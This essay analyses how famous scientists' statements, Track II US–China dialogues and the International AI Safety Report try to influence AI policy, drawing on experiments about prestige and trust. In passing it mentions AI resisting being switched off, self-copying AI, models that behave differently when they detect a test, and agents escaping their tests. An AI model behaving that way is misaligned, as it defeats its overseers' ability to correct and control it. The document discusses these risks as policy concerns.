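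Krishnan was agreeing with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the same White House. Ball criticised the statement's text and ignored its celebrity signatories. He argued that somebody would have to decide when superintelligence was safe and stop everyone else from building it first, and that an organisation with that much power might itself be dangerous. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule that forbade development until someone had proved it safe.

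Tegmark replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* he adds that lawyers can settle the wording once there is political will for a ban. Settling the wording later is a reasonable campaign strategy, but it concedes much of Ball's point. Superintelligence is harder to recognise than a child in a factory, and the statement doesn't tell officials what to do now.

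Statements with more signatories seem to be less specific. The 24 signatories of the IDAIS statement in Beijing agreed on five specific red lines. The hundreds who signed the later call agreed that there should be some red lines, and the tens of thousands who signed the statement on superintelligence agreed on a ban but interpreted it differently.

Organisers still recruit laureates. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports on a declaration from Rome in July 2026, in which Nobel laureates and other experts asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Peace laureates who have campaigned for disarmament are more credible on this subject than musicians. But the word "reckless" weakens the request, because no government thinks its own integration of AI is reckless.

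### What the press did with the IDAIS statements

Famous names like Hinton and Bengio do not always crowd out the proposals in reports on IDAIS. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024), on the Beijing meeting, has roughly 55 words on who signed, including the phrase "godfathers of AI", and roughly 115 on the red lines, mostly quoted from the statement, which is enough to tell a reader what the scientists wanted to prohibit.

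Futurism's coverage of the Venice statement was worse. It gave about 60 words to the signatories and about 50 to emergency planning and red lines, and left out the proposals that developers prove their systems safe and that researchers work on verification. It relied on Hinton's standing but described him as a "Turing Institute computer scientist", presumably a garbled reference to his Turing Award. It also complained that the statement was vague about the risks.

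Noema printed all three Venice proposals in full, but its publisher had hosted the meeting. Noema's editor argued that only disinterested scientists with the "gravitas of knowing the technology from the inside" could counter the companies' money and the governments' security concerns. But most of those scientists now work outside the companies.

The organisers themselves put the names first. CHAI introduced the Ditchley Park meeting as convened by Turing Award winners, and Tsinghua's report on London put a photograph of the four founders above the demands. A handful of articles is limited evidence, but the difference between Silicon UK's and Futurism's coverage may have more to do with the statements than with the scientists. A reporter can quote a rule against AI that copies itself without permission in less time than it takes to explain a "safety assurance framework".

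### A Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper

Experiments can isolate the effect of a name by keeping the text the same. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a paper by two members of their team, the economics Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the young researcher Sabiou Inoua. According to *Pandora's Box*, Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

Huber and colleagues submitted the paper to a finance journal and invited some 3,300 researchers to review it. Some invitations named only Smith as the author, some named only Inoua, and some named no author. Of the researchers who saw Smith's name, 38.5 per cent agreed to review, compared with 30.7 per cent of those who saw no name and 28.5 per cent of those who saw Inoua's.

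People who agree to review a paper because a laureate wrote it may already admire the laureate, which would bias their verdict. To avoid this, the researchers randomly assigned one of the three versions to each reviewer who had accepted without seeing any author's name. The paper was otherwise identical.

| Author shown to the reviewer | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
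| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

Smith's name therefore brought the paper somewhat more readers and much more favourable judgements. Inoua's name led to harsher judgements than no name at all. An organiser might conclude that a statement would do better unsigned than signed only by unknown researchers.

The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors, with an unusually large gap in prestige between them. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* tested whether scientists favour work from prestigious countries and universities, and it suggests that lesser marks of prestige may have little effect. If so, a convenor can't expect a guest whose main distinction is a post at a good university to have the effect of a Nobel laureate.

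### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

Prestige can also be lost. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) measured what people thought of the journal after learning of the endorsement. Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half, chosen at random, read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

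Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 of a standard deviation lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for impartiality than those in the comparison group did, which are large effects for a short message. Zhang also offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. In the comparison group, 37 per cent of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s articles, and the figure was 14 percentage points lower among those who knew of the endorsement.

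The endorsement also lowered trust in American scientists in general, though by less, and *Nature* lost readers for its medical advice. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

Most AI statements, however, back a policy rather than a candidate. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, which found that climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating particular climate policies. The risk for the scientists is that a policy can become associated with one party. When Hinton appears beside Sanders, some viewers may read his position on AI safety as a position on Sanders.

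That is a better justification than publicity for the strange mix of signatories in October 2025. A statement signed by both Bannon and Rice is hard to call partisan. But political names may also do harm. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment on endorsements of the coming COVID-19 vaccine. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, raised Americans' willingness to have the vaccine by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement lowered it by about 9 points and divided the parties. When people saw both, Fauci's endorsement cancelled the harm from Trump's.

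Evidence about Trump and vaccines may not apply directly to Bannon and a statement on superintelligence, but a scientist who signs beside a polarising figure may use some of their credibility just to offset that figure's effect on readers.

### From reviewers and voters to officials

Officials, like the finance reviewers, have too much to read. A famous name probably makes them more likely to read a statement, and perhaps to read it more patiently. The effect could be stronger than in the experiment, because the reviewers were specialists who could judge the paper for themselves, while a minister usually can't judge a claim about neural networks.

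But the reviewers had nothing at stake. Officials are more like Zhang's voters, because they have a party, a budget and a rival government to think about, as well as staff who can ask what a proposal would cost. Zhang describes a theory that when people are unsure how good a source is, they judge it by whether it agrees with what they already believe. An official who thinks AI extinction is nonsense may therefore think less of Turing laureates' judgment after hearing Bengio warn of it. Kratsios was in the same debate as Bengio and still dismissed the risk.

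There seems to be no published experiment in which officials read the same AI warning with and without a laureate's name. It would not be hard to run one with legislative staff, who receive such texts every week. Existing experiments give much stronger support to the idea that famous names bring attention than to the idea that they change policy.

### Yann LeCun disagrees

Journalists often call Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the godfathers of AI, as Silicon UK's *AI leaders warn of extinction risk to humans* did in 2023. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not share the alarm. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that no leaders from Meta had signed its statement.

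LeCun has made roughly three arguments. The first is that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well. The second is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as a social species. The third is that engineers will make AI safe as they build it, much as they made jet engines reliable, by giving AI objectives and limits that it cannot override.

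The first argument no longer gives much reason for calm, because the cyberattacks that the IDAIS signatories warned about in London would use systems descended from the models LeCun had disparaged. The second doesn't answer David Krueger's point about AI resisting being switched off, since an AI could do that without wanting to dominate anyone. So the disagreement is mostly about the third, whether engineers can reliably give a very capable system the objectives they intend. Bengio told the Security Council that scientists do not yet know how to do this, while LeCun expects them to work it out as they go.

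Neither their shared prize nor a count of laureates can settle this. Organisers publish the names of people who signed but not of those who declined, so 15 prize-winning signatories don't show whether most prize-winners agree. Tegmark's remark in the superintelligence announcement that "experts want to ban it" isn't true of at least one of the best-known experts in the world.

The best defence of famous signatories is that a prize earns its holder only a hearing. Officials get more warnings than they can investigate, so it makes sense to start with people who have been right about something difficult in the same field. LeCun's dissent is consistent with this view, because an official should hear him too, and then ask all three prizewinners what evidence would change their minds.

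People find it hard to give a statement a hearing because of who signed it without also giving its argument more credit. Huber's reviewers were trained to judge arguments and had the whole paper in front of them, yet far fewer recommended rejection when they thought a laureate had written it. An official who wants to avoid the same mistake could have an aide remove the names from a statement before anyone in the office assesses it. This would not work for the 2023 statement, which is only 22 words long and gives no argument to assess.

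## Two formats closer to government: the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the International AI Safety Report

A convenor who doubts that officials will act on a statement because a famous scientist signed it can choose a format closer to government. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security since 2019, mainly between former officials and security scholars. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing laureate, leads the International AI Safety Report, but governments asked for it and nominated experts to advise him. Comparing these two with IDAIS helps show what an eminent scientist adds and what else a convenor needs.

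### Former officials and war games

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs the university's side of the dialogue. At the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, described how the dialogue began. After a session on AI at a peace forum in July 2019, people from Brookings proposed regular talks to the centre's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister (presumably Fu Ying). The first round took place that October.

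The two teams have usually met in third countries, but met online during the pandemic. The 14th round was in Munich in February 2026, and CISS (2026) reports that more than 40 members of the two teams attended. Funding comes from the Berggruen Institute, which also hosted IDAIS in Venice, and from the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the time of the webinar, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, and R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT, had also worked in government. Jacquelyn Schneider designs war games at the Hoover Institution. The Chinese team draws on a pool of 20 to 30 experts, and those who spoke at the webinar study cyberspace and international security. None of the people Brookings has presented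 in public is a Turing laureate. CISAC had brought people with similar backgrounds together with eminent physicists, but the Brookings dialogue has mostly taken place without comparably eminent AI scientists.

For the first few years the participants published nothing. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thinks the most useful early exercise was an exchange of memos on how AI systems fail. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts don't know how badly an AI weapon can malfunction, they will expect China to deploy such weapons quickly and be tempted to skip their own safeguards to keep up. The memos showed each team that the other understood the problem. It is unclear whether this reached anyone who buys weapons.

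Schneider wrote scenarios about accidents, such as an AI error that escalates a conventional war, and was careful not to reveal which country had made the mistake. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The Chinese team also wrote some of the scenarios, and Schneider learned a lot about what worried each team from the scenarios it chose.

Edelman makes modest claims for the dialogue. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he explains that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, so outsiders can work out ideas for them, and governments remain free to disown those ideas. He doesn't think unofficial talks can ever claim better access than official ones. Hass adds that some rounds seemed to make no progress and others suddenly made a lot. Xiao believes the dialogue achieved its original aims of communication and mutual understanding,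 but admits that bad relations limited it and that every new batch of sanctions made the talks harder.

### A glossary that keeps the disagreements

Early on, the two teams found that they were using the same words for different things, and they set up a working group on terminology. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed their first six entries. Most were military terms, such as "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", and the rest covered automation and how people and machines interact.

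According to Hass and Kahl in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the experts compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published. They did not try to write a common definition for each term. This is less ambitious than the common definitions in the academies' nuclear glossary, but it may be more useful to negotiators, who need to know what the other side will mean by "autonomous" even if they disagree with the definition. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the working group in 2023, said that a term like "meaningful human control" helped the experts find where their ideas of risk diverged.

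The teams published the glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. In Munich the next month, they were working on what each side means by "loss of control", the risk that most worries the IDAIS scientists.

Xiao said the Chinese team was encouraged by the nuclear glossary that the five official nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work. The National Academies say that project grew out of CISAC's glossary. If so, one unofficial group indirectly encouraged another to start work on AI.

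### Did the dialogue lead to the 2024 nuclear statement?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not rule out using AI elsewhere in the nuclear command system, for example to analyse warnings of an attack. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on such uses unrealistic.

Two months later, Kahl told the Brookings webinar that human control of nuclear launches had been one of the dialogue's areas of agreement and that the participants were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Hass and Kahl had already reported the agreement in April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting.

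Forrest went further and credited the glossary. The dates don't support him, because the teams had agreed on the principle by April and didn't publish the glossary until August.

It is harder to tell whether the governments needed the dialogue. In October 2022, when Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon, the department published a policy review in which the United States promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. So on the American side, the idea more likely came to the dialogue from the government than the other way round.

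Chinese participants may have gone home and reported that the Americans were serious and that the principle would constrain China little. But they may have felt able to agree because they already knew their government would. Sun had good reason to credit his own centre, yet his essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, moves directly from the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 to the presidents' meeting, and describes track II only as a useful supplement.

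Hass called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and said the two delegations had arrived expecting different agendas. If so, Geneva probably didn't produce the agreement by itself, and the unofficial teams may well have helped by showing that both sides could accept the principle. The case for influence is stronger here than for IDAIS and its red lines, because the wording is specific, the written record predates the official statement, and the participants knew people in government. But none of the participants has identified an official who took the idea from the dialogue.

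Former officials in a different series of talks have described how they pass ideas on. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* doesn't name the organisers, but one participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. The American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand and intended to report back afterwards. Another participant, a former senior official, said that people like Shanahan can see their old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer".

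An anonymous participant in the same talks claimed that without such dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable enough with a complicated subject to recommend it to their leaders. That sounds plausible, but the participant has an interest in the dialogues appearing useful. Most Turing laureates also couldn't prepare officials in this way, because they have no former colleagues in the Pentagon.

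### The complaint about too few scientists

A few weeks after the Geneva meeting, Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in unofficial talks on AI come from foreign policy or the military. They thought that scientists and people from industry would make the talks less political and turn them towards practical problems, such as how to test a system for safety. Their complaint deserves some weight because Sun's own centre hosts the Brookings dialogue.

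The webinar offers an example of what they meant. Hass asked why Chinese participants were more doubtful than Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar, believed the methods of the time would not lead to it. Dong suggested that the two countries had different philosophical traditions, and that the Chinese one treated intelligence as something people accumulate through experience. Xiao pointed out that some Chinese scientists strongly expected AGI. Someone who trained large models could have told the group which abilities were still improving and why. That would have been a better guide than either country's philosophy.

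Xu and Sun were not asking for eminent scientists to anchor the talks, however. They liked academic experts partly because they thought such people concentrate on technical questions and avoid being alarmist about existential risk. That may be true of many researchers, but it describes Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao poorly. The talks lacked people who build and test models, few of whom are famous.

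Official talks may need the same people. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts, because the Geneva meeting had stalled.

### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The British government commissioned this account, the International AI Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The UK AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. Bengio has chaired both editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026.

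Governments take part through an advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China nominated Zeng Yi, who later spoke at Bernie Sanders's event. Several other nominees were close to government or held official posts, such as Canada's chief science adviser and a member of the EU's AI office.

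*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second edition was written. More than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. They considered all the comments and used those they found appropriate. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers and Bengio made the final decisions.

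This gives governments less control than they have over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. Governments cannot delete findings they dislike from Bengio's report, but because they have not agreed to the text, they can ignore those findings more easily.

The senior advisers include Hinton, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, who have all taken part in IDAIS. They also include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for doubting that AI will escape human control, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Sceptics could object to a paragraph before it was published, which gives readers more reason to trust the final text than an open statement signed only by people who agree with it.

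Company participation is lopsided. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, but no company from mainland China did. IDAIS has the opposite imbalance, since its company signatories are mostly Chinese.

### Why it recommends no policy

Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence of their dangers arrives slowly. A government that acts early may get stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. The scientists describe the evidence and its gaps, and leave governments to decide which risk to take.

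This restraint probably also makes it easier for governments to take part. A nominee from China, or from a country that opposes regulation, can correct a chapter on cyberattacks without committing their government to anything. IDAIS participants don't have that protection when they sign a demand that governments delay the release of a model.

The report's lack of policy proposals limits how far anyone can trace its influence. If a government introduces a testing rule after reading the report, there is no proposal to compare the rule with. The report may still have shaped how officials understand the problem, as Peter Haas expected expert communities to do, but that effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of everything else they read.

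The report's restraint is also a little at odds with Bengio's campaigning for red lines and a ban on superintelligence. An official who disagrees with those campaigns could suspect that the report is meant to build support for them, which would damage the reputation for impartiality that Haas thought experts depend on. The report's many reviewers offer some protection, as does its disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views. A less famous chair would have raised less suspicion but might also have attracted fewer advisers of Hinton's rank.

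Speed is another weakness. The 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure also soon went out of date. The team has begun to publish shorter updates between editions, including one on safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

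### The 2026 edition in Washington and Beijing

The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when the second was published. The panel list has 29 countries, including China and most of America's closest allies, but not the United States.

The decision fits the hostility to global governance of AI that Michael Kratsios expressed in New Delhi later that month. The report doesn't propose any such governance or make recommendations, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep Washington involved. Many Americans from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and the companies still contributed, so the scientists lost little expertise, though they did lose a government reader.

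China kept its nominee, and China Daily covered the new edition and noted that it makes no policy recommendations. In an essay written before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian used the report to argue that China and the United States should cooperate against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao introduced the report as the work of "Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio" and over 100 experts.

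In September, Xiao (2026), a convenor of the Brookings dialogue, proposed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the official talks use the three categories of risk in the scientists' report as an agenda. Xiao did not mention Bengio this time, and the report was apparently well enough known by then, at least to Xiao, to be cited without the laureate's name.

Bengio and colleagues call their first category "malicious use" and mention groups associated with states among those already using AI in cyber operations. Xiao conveniently renames it "misuse by nonstate actors", which leaves out the hacking that Washington and Beijing accuse each other of. A diplomat would probably have done the same, since neither government would attend a meeting about its own spying.

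Governments have since given Bengio a second mandate. He and Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary findings in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel covers more subjects, including jobs, culture and human rights, while the International AI Safety Report has narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems.

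### Singapore invites the scientists

The Singapore Consensus is closer to government than IDAIS but less so than Bengio's report. It came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025, and it had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China and the United States. It sorts research problems into three groups: how to build trustworthy systems, how to assess their risks, and how to monitor and control them once they are in use.

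The Singapore text is longer and more detailed than most open statements with that many names, probably because it is about research. A scientist can agree that researchers should study deception in AI without agreeing to ban anything, and no government has to change a law.

Singapore kept the exchange going, and a second consensus followed in 2026. Many scientists on its steering committee had also signed IDAIS statements, but in Singapore at least one government is certain to hear the results and can fund some of the research. Americans and Chinese can also visit Singapore more easily than each other's countries.

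Singapore convened the scientists, but the governments they most needed to persuade were those of the United States and China. Even an excellent testing programme in Singapore might not affect what OpenAI or DeepSeek releases. A mandate gives a scientist an official audience only among the governments that issued it, and Bengio's report faced the same limit after the United States withdrew its support.

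### Are safety researchers and security experts separate worlds?

Little of this work reaches American policy. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus prize essay, Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues that this is because Americans who hold unofficial talks with the Chinese and those who brief Congress on AI belong to "largely separate professional worlds". Foundations that see AI safety as a global public good pay for the dialogues. The think tanks that influence Congress rely more on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and they want the United States to stay ahead of China, so American and Chinese researchers cooperate best where they have the least influence.

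Li sees a different difficulty in China, where experts are closer to the state. Their ideas reach the government more easily, but their foreign colleagues can't be sure how independent they are.

The American half of the argument fits IDAIS quite well, since IDAIS has private donors and no reported meetings with serving American officials. It is much less convincing for Li's main example, the Brookings dialogue. The leader of that dialogue's American team had run policy at the Pentagon, a post deep inside the security establishment.

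Party politics may explain more of that dialogue's recent limits. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and Edelman under Barack Obama. Former officials lose much of their access when the other party wins, so a convenor who relies on them might benefit from recruiting from both parties. A laureate's reputation has the advantage of outlasting an administration, but it hasn't yet secured much access in Washington under Trump.

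By the autumn of 2026 the two groups had also begun to use the same terms. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event at which specialists on China discussed how to test for loss of control and how to build secure environments to contain models during tests. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, preferred standards and guidelines to arms control as a template for AI, partly because nobody has the data that arms control would need.

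Brookings and Carnegie already worked with Chinese experts, so their interest is weak evidence that more hawkish think tanks would be interested. Their interest also came after the attack on Hugging Face, which had given security specialists a practical reason to care about AI agents that escape their tests.

Xiao describes a related problem as an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety groups know most about the newest systems, while governments have the power to act. Xiao wants more regular channels between them, but thinks the main obstacles to cooperation between the two countries are political. If that is right, better channels within each country will achieve little while each new sanction makes the next meeting more difficult.

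### Standards, jobs and briefings

Li proposes three remedies for the gap. The first is to appoint people to carry results from unofficial dialogues to the bodies that write technical standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the TC260 committee in China. Li complains that nothing brings the Brookings glossary into NIST's work. CISAC's nuclear glossary shows that such a text can reach governments, and Lewis's preference for standards suggests that the idea would meet less resistance than a treaty. But NIST would be an odd destination for the glossary's first entries. The Pentagon handles "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", and the American definitions already came from the American government. The newer entries, such as those on loss of control, would suit NIST better.

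Li also wants governments to hire people from the dialogues. Li's example is Jade Leung, who worked on AI governance at Oxford and later at OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Someone in her position can draw on that experience every day, whereas a visiting laureate gets half an hour with officials. Such hiring would be difficult in the United States, where a dialogue participant applying for a security job would have to explain years of contact with Chinese experts. Few laureates would want a government job, and chairing an official report, as Bengio does, is about as close as most of them will come to having one.

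Finally, Li recommends regular briefings and suggests that Congress treat unofficial dialogues as a source of intelligence about China rather than a concession to it. Shanahan's group was already briefing the Pentagon in 2024, so the practice works when officials want to listen. Describing the talks as intelligence might appeal to a sceptical senator, but Chinese participants would hear about it, and their superiors might then forbid them to speak freely or to come at all. The former official in Thailand was relaxed about intelligence gathering and assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, but a Chinese scientist with a security-conscious employer may have to be more careful.

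None of these remedies was in place when the two governments started talking again. Li had doubted that any bilateral framework on AI would emerge under the Trump administration. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit, the two countries agreed on an official dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next round due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Xiao had called for emergency contact points earlier that month, but the American side made the formal proposal, and many others had suggested something similar.

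The talks were also handled by officials whom neither format had been designed to reach. Kahl's former colleagues work in a different department from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, alongside discussions of tariffs and a new trade board, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026).

As of mid-November the round had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The staff will have to decide quickly whether a malfunctioning model is dangerous enough to tell a rival about. That will take engineers who know the newest systems, working with officials who have the authority to decide.
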